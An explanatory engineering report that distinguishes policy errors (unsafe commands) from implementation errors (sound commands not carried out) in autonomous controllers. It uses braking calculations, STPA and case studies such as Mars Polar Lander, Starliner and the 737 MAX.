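# Policy Errors and Implementation Errors in Autonomous Controllers, and How Safety Assurance Handles Each

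## The control loop and the words used for its faults

An autonomous controller is the part of a machine that reads measurements and issues commands without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robots use them. Some controllers follow decision rules that engineers wrote by hand, while others learn their rules through training.

A controller can contribute to harm in two ways. In a policy error, the controller issues an unsafe or poor command when a better one was available. In an implementation error, the controller issues the right command, but a physical defect or outside disturbance prevents the machine from carrying it out or the command from having its intended effect. Both errors can lead to the same collision, but they require different repairs, and a safety engineer needs different evidence to rule out each one. For example, proof that the brakes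 are reliable does not show that the controller will use them in time.

### A braking example

A driverless car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead. Full braking slows it at 6 m/s². A car that brakes steadily at a deceleration *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which here comes to

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

The car can therefore stop with 11.7 m to spare. If the distance *d* to the obstacle is too short to stop in, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*ad*).

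In case A, the controller starts braking 15 m too late, a delay of 0.75 seconds at this speed. The brakes then work perfectly, but only 30 m of road remain, and the car hits the obstacle at

√(400 − 2 × 6 × 30) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s.

In case B, the controller commands full braking at once, with all 45 m in hand, but only 60% of the braking takes effect. The deceleration is 3.6 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 400 / 7.2 = 55.6 m, and the car hits the obstacle at

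√(400 − 2 × 3.6 × 45) = √76 ≈ 8.7 m/s.

Case A is a policy error and case B is an implementation error. The impact is harder in case B only because of the numbers chosen; a controller that braked 20 m late would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. With fully working brakes, the controller can start braking up to 11.7 m, or 0.58 seconds, late and still avoid a collision. If it brakes on time, a deceleration of 4.4 m/s², about 74% of full braking, is enough.

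### Round the loop

Control engineers describe a system like this car as a loop. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out a generic version in their handbook on STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards by examining each command in a control loop. In the car, the loop starts with sensors, which measure its speed and the distance to the obstacle. The controller uses these measurements to update its process model, a running estimate of its situation, here a speed of 20 m/s and an obstacle 45 m away. Its control algorithm turns that estimate into a command, such as full braking. An actuator, here the brake system, turns the command into force. The force acts on the plant, which is the physical thing under control, here the car on its road. The sensors then measure the new speed and distance, and this feedback starts the next round.

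Case A goes wrong inside the controller. The sensors reported the obstacle and the brakes were ready, but the command came late, perhaps because the rule set the braking point too close to the obstacle or because the computation took too long. Leveson and Thomas give a similar scenario for an aircraft's automatic brakes, in which slow processing in the brake control unit delays the brake command after touchdown. The algorithm can also act on a wrong process model. In another of their scenarios, the measured wheel speed momentarily drops to zero while the anti-skid system is operating, so the control unit treats the aircraft as stopped and sends no brake command while the aircraft is still rolling.

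Case B goes wrong after the command has left the controller. In the aircraft, a wiring error may keep the command from reaching the actuator, the actuator may respond slowly, or a leak may leave too little hydraulic pressure. The brakes may also engage fully and still not slow the aircraft because its wheels are sliding on a film of water, even though nothing on board is broken. In the car, a patch of ice or a leaking brake line could reduce deceleration from 6 to 3.6 m/s², and either would make case B an implementation error. An implementation error can also produce an action the controller never commanded, as when a faulty hydraulic valve applies an aircraft's brakes during takeoff.

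This division is part of the STPA method. The analyst first lists the commands that could be unsafe, then asks why the controller might issue them and, separately, why the system might fail to carry out a safe command.

In case A the car slows at exactly the rate the controller commanded, so comparing the command with the response reveals no fault. In case B the controller commands 6 m/s² and the sensors measure 3.6. During gentle braking, feedback would let the controller make up the shortfall by commanding more, but here it is already commanding full braking.

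### Policies and how training produces them

A policy is the rule by which a controller maps what it knows about its situation to a command. An engineer could write one for the car in a line: brake fully once the distance to an obstacle falls to the stopping distance plus five metres. In reinforcement learning, a program arrives at the rule by trial and error instead. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and after each step receives a number called the reward, which is high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, write the aim of training as

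π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ | π ].

Here π is a policy, *r*ₜ is the reward at time step *t*, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps ahead has about 37% of its full weight. The best policy, π*, has the highest expected total. The policy can learn what the designers care about, including safety, only through the reward and the situations met in training. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that an overprotective reward can remove the benefit of using reinforcement learning, while a liberal one can raise the risk considerably. A car rewarded mainly for short journeys, with a light penalty for close approaches, could well learn to brake as late as the one in case A.

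A policy trained with modern methods is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can look up the braking point. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore study the policy's behavior. They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into phases such as obstacle avoidance and landing. In each phase they look for commands that are too strong or too weak, too early or too late, missing, or wrong for the context. The late braking of case A would count as a timing violation. They also disturb the drone from outside the policy, with actuators that lag by up to five time steps or respond noisily, and with winds of up to 40 mph. Those tests resemble case B, although they also show how the policy responds to a weak actuator.

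### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable computing use "failure", "error" and "fault" in fixed senses. The standard definitions are in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until circumstances activate it.

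Suppose a leak in a hydraulic line caused case B. The leak is the fault, the low pressure in the line is the error, and the failure is that the brakes deliver 3.6 m/s² instead of 6. A component's failure is in turn a fault in the system that contains it, so for the car as a whole, the weak brakes are the fault and the collision is the failure. In case A, the fault is a braking rule that was badly set during the car's development. It stays dormant as long as the road is empty. When an obstacle appears, the rule yields a braking point 15 m too close to it, which is the error, and the late command is the controller's failure.

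In this vocabulary, an error is a condition inside a system. In "policy error" and "implementation error", the word has its looser, everyday meaning of something going wrong, either an unsafe command or a sound command that does not have its proper effect. "Implementation" here means carrying out a command, whereas programmers use it to mean writing code. If a programmer's typing mistake makes the controller brake late, the result is a policy error. Leveson and Thomas use the programmers' sense when they list a "flawed implementation of the specified control algorithm" among the causes of unsafe commands.

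Safety engineers also sort faults by origin. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes random faults, which come from ageing, wear or electromagnetic radiation, from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification, design or construction. In many cases, policy errors are systematic and implementation errors are random, but implementation errors can also be systematic. For example, a wiring mistake repeated in every car of a production run is a systematic fault that stops a correct brake command from arriving.

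Whether a policy error involves a fault depends on how broadly "fault" is defined. Gleirscher and Kugele describe a warehouse robot that could kill someone without any component failing, because it has no function for stopping early when an obstacle moves. They add that one may or may not count the missing function as a systematic fault. It is a fault under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, who judge failure against the system's purpose and treat an inadequate specification as a fault. The review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* uses the term even more broadly, giving poor lighting as an example of a fault because it can disrupt a robot's face recognition. Other engineers reserve the word for broken parts, and safety standards have had to adopt one usage or another.

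### Hazards and safety cases

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas define it more strictly, as a state that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings and that the designers never want. One of their examples is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. They class brake failure as a possible cause of a hazard. Bragg and Habli use a looser definition, "a potential source of harm", and give the example of high-pressure gas in a canister. Under the stricter definition, the gas would not count, because the canister is meant to hold it under pressure. The hazard would be pressure beyond what the walls can bear.

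In both case A and case B, the hazard is that the car needs more road to stop than it has, but the hazard begins at different times. In case A, the car is safe until it passes the 33.3 m mark without braking. In case B, the car is already in the hazardous state when the controller sends its command, because it needs 55.6 m to stop and has 45 m. The controller does not detect this, and a faster reaction would not have helped.

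A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It begins with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Bragg and Habli sketch one for a system that keeps learning in use. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which requires defining "acceptably" and the environment. They support it with claims that the present configuration is safe, that the system can change its behaviour in response to reward or cost without adding hazardous behaviour, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. They leave the evidence for these claims to later work.

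For the braking car, a safety case would need to support at least two claims, that the controller commands full braking while the obstacle is still at least 33.3 m away and that the brakes then deliver 6 m/s² on the roads where the car is allowed to drive. Case A defeats the first claim, and case B defeats the second. The designers can relax one requirement by tightening the other. If they can show that the controller always commands full braking at least 45 m from the obstacle, the brakes need to deliver only 4.4 m/s².

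### Mistakes and slips

Psychologists drew a similar distinction in human behaviour before anyone applied it to learned controllers. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one example, Norman means to drive to the fish shop but follows the more familiar route home. Norman excluded errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, uses "mistake" for a failure of planning, in which the actions go as intended but the plan is inadequate. For example, a physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while a junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the usual dose of a drug, unaware that such patients need a different one, has made a mistake.

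Medicine later adopted terms even closer to the engineering pair. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the most common definition of error in the medical literature comes from the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err is Human* and includes errors of planning and errors of execution. These resemble policy errors and implementation errors, respectively.

In both fields, acts that look alike can be different kinds of error. Reason classes a nurse's late delivery of a dose as a lapse, a failure of memory in carrying out a sound plan. The car in case A also acts late, but its delay comes from the controller's choice of when to brake.

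The parallel is weakest on where the error arises. A slip arises in the attention or memory of the person who formed the plan, while an implementation error arises outside the controller, in an actuator or on the road. If a pilot means to lower the landing gear but moves the wrong lever, a psychologist would call this a slip, even though the aircraft's machinery may carry out the wrong command perfectly.

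## The two classes defined

Analysts using STPA separate the two classes by asking both why a controller might give an unsafe command and why the system might fail to carry out a safe one. Leveson and Thomas call the answers loss scenarios. Their running example is the automatic brake of an airliner, which slows the aircraft after touchdown without the pilots pressing the pedals.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

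No command is unsafe everywhere, or engineers would leave it out of the design. Full braking is right after touchdown and dangerous during takeoff. Leveson and Thomas therefore tie each unsafe command to a context, and count it as unsafe if it leads to a hazard there under worst-case conditions. This can happen in four ways:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires. The automatic brake sends no brake command after landing.
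- The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the situation. It brakes during a normal takeoff, brakes too weakly after landing, or brakes harder on one side and turns the aircraft.
- The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a continuous command too soon or keeps it up too long. It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

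Leveson and Thomas state that this list is provably complete. The heading for some entries depends on how the commands are defined. For example, if the controller sends separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, releasing the brakes too soon counts as giving the stop command too early.

The context must be the true state of the aircraft, as in "brakes during a normal takeoff". An entry such as "brakes when it wrongly registers a landing" is improper because it mixes the unsafe command with one of its possible causes. An entry stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, such as pilots who can brake by hand, since the safeguard may fail. The analyst then restates each entry as a requirement, such as "the automatic brake must not brake during a normal takeoff". None of this requires knowing how the controller reaches its decisions, so the method works for a neural network as well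 as for hand-written rules.

### Why a controller gives an unsafe command

Leveson and Thomas group the causes under four headings. One is failure of the controller itself, as when the brake computer breaks down or loses power during landing and sends no command. STPA groups this with the unsafe commands because it happens in the controller, although the failure is also a physical defect.

Another heading is a flawed control algorithm. The programmers may have coded the specified rule wrongly, the rule may have been wrong from the start, or a sound rule may have become unsuitable as the aircraft aged or its use changed. A common flaw is to assume that earlier commands worked. For example, the automatic brake may withhold a brake command because its algorithm is written as if a previous command had taken effect and the aircraft were already slowing. Here an implementation error leads to a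 policy error. The same heading covers people, as when the brake computer shows a fault warning and the crew leave the computer on because their procedures do not tell them to switch it off.

A controller can also receive an unsafe instruction from another controller. For example, a car's route planner might direct the car into a closed lane, and the steering controller would carry out the instruction correctly. In such cases, the analyst looks for the cause in the controller that gave the instruction.

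The remaining category is a wrong process model. The feedback may be wrong, late or missing, the design may include no sensor for the quantity that matters, or the controller may misread correct feedback, as with the momentary zero in wheel speed described earlier. In another scenario, the controller's model shows an aircraft still in flight after it has landed because no touchdown signal has arrived. Leveson and Thomas consider this scenario complete only when it explains why the signal is missing, for instance because a filter delays the wheel-speed reading or because switches disagree when the aircraft lands in a crosswind. In a neural network trained to turn sensor readings directly into commands, the estimate and the rule may not exist as separate parts, so an analyst may be unable to tell a bad estimate from a bad rule.

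### Why a safe command has no effect

A command travels to the plant along what Leveson and Thomas call the control path, which may be a single actuator or a long chain of switches, routers and satellites. The command may never reach the actuator, or may arrive late, garbled or out of order. The actuator may lack power, respond too weakly, or carry out a conflicting command from another controller. It may also act without a command. The wiring error, slow brakes and faulty valve described earlier are all failures of the control path, as is an attack that floods the communication link and blocks the brake command.

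Implementation errors can also have causes in the plant. The handbook counts the aircraft's hydraulic supply as part of the plant, so a failed pump that leaves the brakes short of pressure is one such cause. Another analyst might place the pump inside the actuator, but the result would still be an implementation error. The film of water described earlier is also a cause in the plant. In another scenario, nothing is broken, but an earlier command has switched the wheel brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the brake computer, so the computer's later commands have no effect. Whether the earlier command was itself unsafe is a separate question about whoever gave it. An attacker could cause the same problem by injecting the mode command.

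### Thomas's four classes of scenario

The handbook gives analysts long lists of causes to consider but little guidance on how to search them. Thomas, who co-wrote it, has worked on a stricter procedure since at least 2016. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts every scenario by the place in the control loop where things first go wrong. Its worked example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, and the unsafe command is to switch off the engines while the lander is still in the air. The table shows the four scenarios for the lander beside the matching ones for a car that fails to brake.

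| Where it goes wrong | Lander: engines off in the air | Car: no braking before an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The touchdown signal correctly shows the lander in the air, but the computer switches the engines off | The sensors report the obstacle, but the controller sends no brake command |
| Feedback | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown signal does not show this | The obstacle is there, but the sensors do not report it |
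| Control path | The computer does not command a switch-off, but the engines receive one | The controller commands braking, but the brakes do not receive the command |
| Plant | The engines receive no switch-off command, but stop anyway | The brakes receive the command, but the car does not slow |

The controller and feedback rows cover the reasons the controller would give an unsafe command. For the other two rows, Thomas inverts the unsafe command. The analyst assumes that the controller acts correctly and looks for ways the outcome could be the same as if it had not. Policy errors and implementation errors therefore come in matching pairs, so an analyst who has found one knows which counterpart to look for. Each of the four kinds of unsafe command has its own version of the four rows, which makes 16 templates. The analyst fills in a template before looking for detailed causes, first those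 in which a part fails and then those in which every part works as specified.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) lists eight years of trials in fields including nuclear power, aviation, cars and software, and reports that every trial found scenarios that earlier work had missed. These results come from the method's developer, and several of the trials are theses from Thomas's university, MIT. Thomas also acknowledges that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether an analysis takes longer.

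### When a decision counts as a policy error

STPA's definition of an unsafe command does not require that the controller had a safer alternative. Such a condition is needed because a controller can make the best available choice and still crash. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) include this condition in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. They contrast two crashes, one in which a car accelerates towards a wall and one in which an object strikes the car. They fault the policy only in the first, where a different choice could have avoided the crash.

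Their definition starts from a model that lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state, and every outcome each action can have. Some states are harmful in themselves, such as a crash. For a policy π and a state *s*, they define a value

*V*^π(*s*) = 1 if *s* is harmful,
*V*^π(*s*) = 0 if *s* is a goal, where the run ends without harm,
*V*^π(*s*) = the largest *V*^π(*s*′) among the possible next states *s*′, otherwise.

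The value of a policy in state *s* is 1 if following it from there can end in harm, however unlikely that is, and 0 if it cannot. *V*\*(*s*) is the lowest value that any policy achieves from *s*. A state is safe if *V*\*(*s*) = 0, meaning that some policy avoids harm from there under every outcome. A decision is a fault if the policy makes it in a safe state and it can lead to an unsafe one. This definition of "fault" is narrower than the one used in dependable computing.

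In this example, the braking car is again travelling at 20 m/s, this time towards a stopped van that may drive off at the last moment. Every half second, or 10 m at that speed, the controller chooses whether to brake fully or carry on. Full braking stops the car in 33.3 m.

| State | Brake | Carry on | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m from the van | Clear | 35 m | Yes |
| 35 m from the van | Clear | 25 m | Yes |
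| 25 m from the van | Clear or crash | Clear or crash | No |
| Clear | – | – | Yes |
| Crash | – | – | No |

The last column comes from working backwards from the crash. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes this method. The set of unsafe states starts with the crash, and a state is added when every action available in it has at least one outcome already in the set. The 25 m state is added because the car can no longer stop and the van may not move, so both actions can end in a crash. At 35 m, braking still stops the car with 1.7 m to spare, so that state is not added, and neither is the 45 m state.

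A policy that carries on until 25 m and then brakes commits only one fault, which is carrying on at 35 m and giving up the last chance of certain safety. Carrying on at 45 m is not a fault, because the car can still stop from 35 m. Braking at 25 m is not a fault either, although it is the last command before the crash, because no better command remains. The decision at 35 m is a fault even if the van drives off in time and nobody is hurt. If the van instead swerves in from a side road and stops 25 m ahead of the car, the car may crash without any fault in the policy. Counting crashes is therefore a poor way to count policy errors.

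Jain and colleagues use the separate term "bug" for a state from which the policy can run into harm that another policy would avoid. In the example, the states at 45 m and 35 m are both bugs. In their own illustration, a car accelerates towards a wall, and the corner it turned 27 steps earlier is also a bug, even if it took the corner perfectly. A bug shows that something goes wrong later in the run, while a fault identifies the decision to repair. In almost all their test runs, they found just one fault.

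The definition is strict because it ignores how likely an outcome is. If the model included the possibility of a speeding truck hitting the car in any state, no state except the goal would be safe, and hardly any decision could be a fault. Whether a decision counts as a fault therefore depends on which outcomes the modellers include. The definition also assumes that the controller knows exactly which state it is in, but real controllers don't, because their sensors are imperfect.

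### Unsafe and merely poor decisions

A policy error can also be a command that is safe but needlessly poor. In the van example, a policy that brakes at 45 m and one that brakes at 35 m both have a value of 0, so the safety test cannot rank them. A car that never moved would get the same perfect score. Engineers need a second measure, such as travel time or fuel use, to find poor decisions.

Jain and colleagues adapted a framework by Steinmetz and colleagues that was built around such a measure. In that framework, a state is a bug if the policy fails to reach the goal from it although a route exists, or reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the same broad idea, that a policy contains a bug if another policy does better. By that standard, almost every learned policy has bugs, though most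 of them are harmless.

The policy with the highest expected reward can still count as faulty. Suppose a shortcut earns a delivery robot 2 points more than the long way round but brings a 1% chance of a collision, for which the designers have set a penalty of 100 points. The risk lowers the expected reward by 1 point, so a policy trained to maximise expected reward takes the shortcut. If the long way is free of danger, Jain and colleagues would call that decision a fault. The designers would have to raise the penalty above 200 points before a policy trained this way would take the long way. This kind of policy error comes from the reward, so it can occur even when training has worked perfectly.

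### When an outcome counts as an implementation error

The same kind of model gives a matching definition for implementation errors. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that the design assumes can follow when the controller commands action *a* in state *s*. An implementation error occurs when the controller commands a sound action *a* and one of two things happens:

- the machine applies an action that differs from *a*, or
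- the machine applies *a*, but the plant ends up in a state outside *T*(*s*, *a*).

A leaking brake line that weakens the braking force causes an action different from the one commanded. Ice causes an unexpected response, because the brakes grip the discs as commanded but the car keeps sliding. No actuator reproduces a command exactly, so the design also has to state a tolerance. A brake that delivers 5.9 m/s² of deceleration when the controller commands 6 m/s² has not meaningfully failed.

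Under this definition, the class of an error depends on what the designers assumed. Case B of the braking example, in which the car slowed at 3.6 m/s², was an implementation error because the design assumed 6 m/s². At 3.6 m/s² the car needs 55.6 m to stop, so if the designers had declared it fit for roads on which it can slow no faster than that, waiting until 45 m to brake would have been a policy error. Jain and colleagues state their assumption explicitly in one of their test problems, where a truck's attempts to speed up or slow down may fail. Because they list failure as a possible outcome, not allowing for it is a policy error.

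Engineers also identify the two errors differently. For an implementation error, they compare the command, the response and the written assumption, and a recording of the drive may be enough to do this. For a policy error, they have to show that a better command existed by working out what would have happened if the controller had given it. Both errors can occur in one crash, as when a car brakes too late and its brakes are weak.

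### Two spacecraft

Mars Polar Lander is a well-documented example of a policy error. The lander was to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and its descent engines. Its software had to switch the engines off at touchdown, which sensitive sensors in the legs were meant to detect. As Leveson and Thomas recount, the legs shook when they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors produced a false touchdown signal. Engineers knew this could happen, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software switched the engines off 40 m above the surface, and according to Thomas the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h. The lander sent no data during the descent, so this is only the most probable account.

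On this account, no part broke. The sensors responded to vibration as specified, the software ran as written, and the engines shut down on command. The lander could still have landed safely if the software had kept the engines firing. The fault lies in the policy despite the false signal, because a better rule could have allowed for it. Thomas suggests ignoring touchdown signals until late in the descent, filtering out very short ones, or checking the height by radar. The software also had no requirement to keep the engines on unless a landing signal was active at that moment. The safety assessment relied on methods for finding failed parts, and it missed this gap.

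The thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner capsule are an example of an implementation error. In June 2024, on its first flight with a crew, five of its small steering thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, according to NASA's *Boeing's Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the later investigation report, which found that the capsule could no longer move forward and could not have docked in that condition. The crew manually held it 200 m from the station while ground teams test-fired the thrusters. They recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked. When NASA released the investigation report in February 2026, it classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of maneuverability and the financial damage.

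The guidance system needed forward thrust and the thrusters did not supply it. SpaceQ (2026) lists the report's probable causes and contributing factors: some of the oxidizer the thrusters need to burn their fuel had vaporized on its way to them, deformed Teflon parts in the valves had restricted the flow, and the guidance system's many firing requests had put mechanical demand on the hardware. The last factor means this was not purely an implementation error, since a gentler firing pattern might have spared the thrusters, and choosing the pattern is a matter of policy. The design's assumptions had also failed. The Space Review reports that tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight had shown a risk of the thrusters running hotter than their qualified limits. Starliner's trouble was therefore partly systematic, and replacing the five thrusters with identical new ones would not have fixed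 it.

### Other names for the two classes

"Policy error" and "implementation error" are not standard terms. Each field has its own terms, and few match exactly. In ISO 21448, a car industry standard, a "functional insufficiency" is a shortcoming of specification or performance that causes hazardous behaviour without any faulty part. Its companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

| Field | Nearest term for a policy error | Nearest term for an implementation error |
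|---|---|---|
| STPA | Unsafe control action | Control action improperly executed or not executed |
| Thomas's scenarios | Unsafe controller behavior, unsafe feedback | Unsafe control execution, unsafe process behavior |
| Policy testing | Fault, bug | No settled term |
| Road-vehicle standards | Functional insufficiency | Malfunction |
| Control engineering | Design or tuning error | Actuator fault, plant fault, disturbance |
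| Psychology | Mistake | Slip, lapse |
| Medicine | Error of planning | Error of execution |

"Fault" needs the most care because its meaning varies. In control engineering it usually means a broken part, while Jain and colleagues use it to mean a bad decision. Usage differs even within policy testing. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) maps the faults of a simulated moon lander across four million starting conditions, each a different initial push. It counts a starting condition as a fault if the policy fails from there, whether or not another policy could have succeeded.

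"Implementation error" can also mislead, because programmers may use it to mean a coding error. After Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, NASA and Boeing set up a team to review three main anomalies, two of which were software coding errors. In this report's terms, either coding error would be a policy error if it made the controller issue a wrong command.

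## Cases that fit neither class cleanly

The definitions easily separate a late brake command from a leaking brake line. They are harder to apply in the six cases below, where a broken part makes the controller choose badly, the controller has information that a part is weak, or one controller sends commands to another.

### A false sensor reading

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, became too high. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* in 2019. According to the Associated Press article *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots,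 maintenance*, the committee found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which gave false readings.

A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarizes the Ethiopian investigators' final report of December 2022. The investigators concluded that the most probable cause was MCAS responding to a false reading with repeated nose-down inputs, which put the aircraft into a dive of 33,000 feet per minute (about 168 m/s). They listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor. The US National Transportation Safety Board contested the report two days after its release.

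MCAS made a policy error on both accounts. The angle-of-attack reading was false, but the aircraft's tail surfaces moved as MCAS commanded, so the error was in the command itself. A better command was also available. The aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and MCAS could have stayed off when the two disagreed. Even with one sensor, MCAS could have followed a more cautious rule and pushed the nose down once instead of repeatedly.

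The Ethiopian report calls the nose-down inputs "uncommanded", which is true if the pilots are the controller and MCAS is part of the machinery. On that view, the aircraft acted without a command, which is an implementation error. Boeing's design also relied on the pilots to correct such a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer. KNKT concluded that the design's assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect.

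### A hardware fault inside the network

A chip stores a neural network's weights as bits. Radiation, low voltage or a manufacturing defect can flip some of those bits and change the network's output, so that the actuators carry out the wrong command.

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, measured the effect of such flips on two simulated systems: an agent that crosses a grid of cells to reach a goal, and a drone that steers by camera and flies until it hits something. In the grid task they flipped up to 1% of the bits and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Flips that corrupted a value for one step had a negligible effect because the agent could make up for one wrong move, but flips in memory did far more harm because they affected every later step.

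They then added a range check. After training, they recorded the range of values in each layer of the network and widened it by 10%. When a value fell outside that range, the system skipped the operations that used that value. When the weights contained flipped bits, the check doubled the grid agent's success rate and improved the drone's flight by 39%. It added less than 3% to the running time.

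More recent work shows that some networks tolerate bit flips much better than others. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that plays Minecraft, in which a language model plans the subtasks and a smaller network chooses each action. The agent's success rate collapsed when about 1 in 50 million bits in the planner's calculations were wrong, but the smaller network tolerated errors up to about 1 in 10,000. The planner runs rarely, so one bad instruction can misdirect many steps, whereas the smaller network chooses again at every step and often has several acceptable actions.

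Real defects may also differ from random bit flips. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-center graphics chip and examined the errors that occurred without any warning. About half of the corrupted values were zero. Nearly all the rest looked like ordinary numbers, and fewer than 40% of these had a single flipped bit. A zero would normally pass a range check, so the check may protect less well against such defects than against the random flips that Wan and colleagues used. However, a drone's chip may fail differently from a data-center chip.

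Under the definitions, a bit flip that changes the command causes a policy error, because the command is already wrong when it leaves the controller. STPA also classes it as an unsafe command. Yet the trained policy may have been sound. If the analyst counts only that policy as the controller and treats the chip as equipment that carries it out, the same flip causes an implementation error. Running the recorded inputs through a clean copy of the network would show whether the trained policy itself produces the wrong command.

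Flips during training are easier to classify. In a version of the grid task where the agent stored its estimates in a table instead of a network, Wan and colleagues flipped 1% of the bits at a single point in training. The final success rate was 95% when the flips came at the start and 30% when they came near the end. An agent released after such training has a bad rule even if its own chip is flawless, so its wrong moves are policy errors.

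### Good brakes on a wet road

Friction between tyre and road limits a car's deceleration to μ*g*, where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is 9.8 m/s². If rain lowers μ to 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s², and a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 51 m to stop. If an obstacle appears 45 m ahead, the car hits it at about 7 m/s even if it brakes at this limit immediately.

In ordinary rain, the controller made a policy error before it braked, by driving too fast. A car declared fit for rain has to allow for wet roads, and at 18.8 m/s or less it would have stopped in time. If the operating conditions exclude rain, the controller was wrong to keep driving once it could detect the rain and stop safely. The case looks like an implementation error because full braking was the right command, even though the brakes worked.

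A car may also slide on a patch of oil spilled on a dry road. If the car could not detect the oil and its designers did not require it to allow for oil on every road, its speed was sound and the slide is an implementation error. The braking command can also contribute to a slide. A locked wheel usually grips less than a turning one, so a controller that locks the wheels when lighter braking would have stopped the car sooner makes a policy error on any surface.

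### Brakes known to be weak

Suppose the controller knows that the brakes deliver only 60% of their normal effect, or 3.6 m/s². With 45 m of clear road in view, the highest speed from which the car can stop is

√(2 × 3.6 × 45) = √324 = 18 m/s.

Although the broken part is the brake, driving at 20 m/s is now a policy error because the controller had enough information to choose a safer speed. If an obstacle then appears at 45 m, full braking is still the right command, but the vehicle is going too fast to stop in time.

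The 18 m/s limit assumes an instant reaction. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a fuller stopping distance for checking a robot's commands before it moves:

*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/2*a* + margin.

Here τ is the delay between sensing and braking, and *a* is the deceleration available at the time, which may differ from the value in the specification. With a delay of half a second and no margin, the car's limit falls to 16.3 m/s.

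If the brakes instead weaken without warning, 20 m/s is a sound choice, as in case B of the braking example, and the crash is an implementation error. In a middle case, the controller has not detected the loss but could have inferred it. A controller that uses feedback has to command about 3.3 m/s² to slow gently at 2 m/s² with these brakes. If it has done this at every stop for a week and still plans for full braking, its choice of speed is a policy error.

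Information about a fault helps only if the controller can use it. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked the joints of a simulated robot arm one at a time while a learned policy controlled the arm from camera images and a written instruction. The policy's success rate fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4%. One correction method was given the identity of the locked joint and adjusted each movement to compensate, but success was slightly lower, at 46.8%. A second method, which inferred the fault from recent joint motion and had learned to steer the arm back towards the path it would have followed with working joints, reached 55.2%.

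### A lost command that the controller does not repeat

Suppose the car's controller sends a brake command once, a communication fault loses the command, and the controller assumes the brakes are on. Losing the command is an implementation error, but failing to resend it is a policy error if the speed readings show the car is not slowing.

The implementation error alone does not necessarily cause a crash. In the braking example the car had 0.58 seconds to spare, so a controller that checks the speed every tenth of a second has time to detect the lost command and send it again. If the controller takes a full second to do this, only 25 m remain when braking starts, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the car has no sensor to detect the lost command, the missing feedback is a design flaw, and the controller would resend the command only if its rule is to repeat every brake command as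 a precaution.

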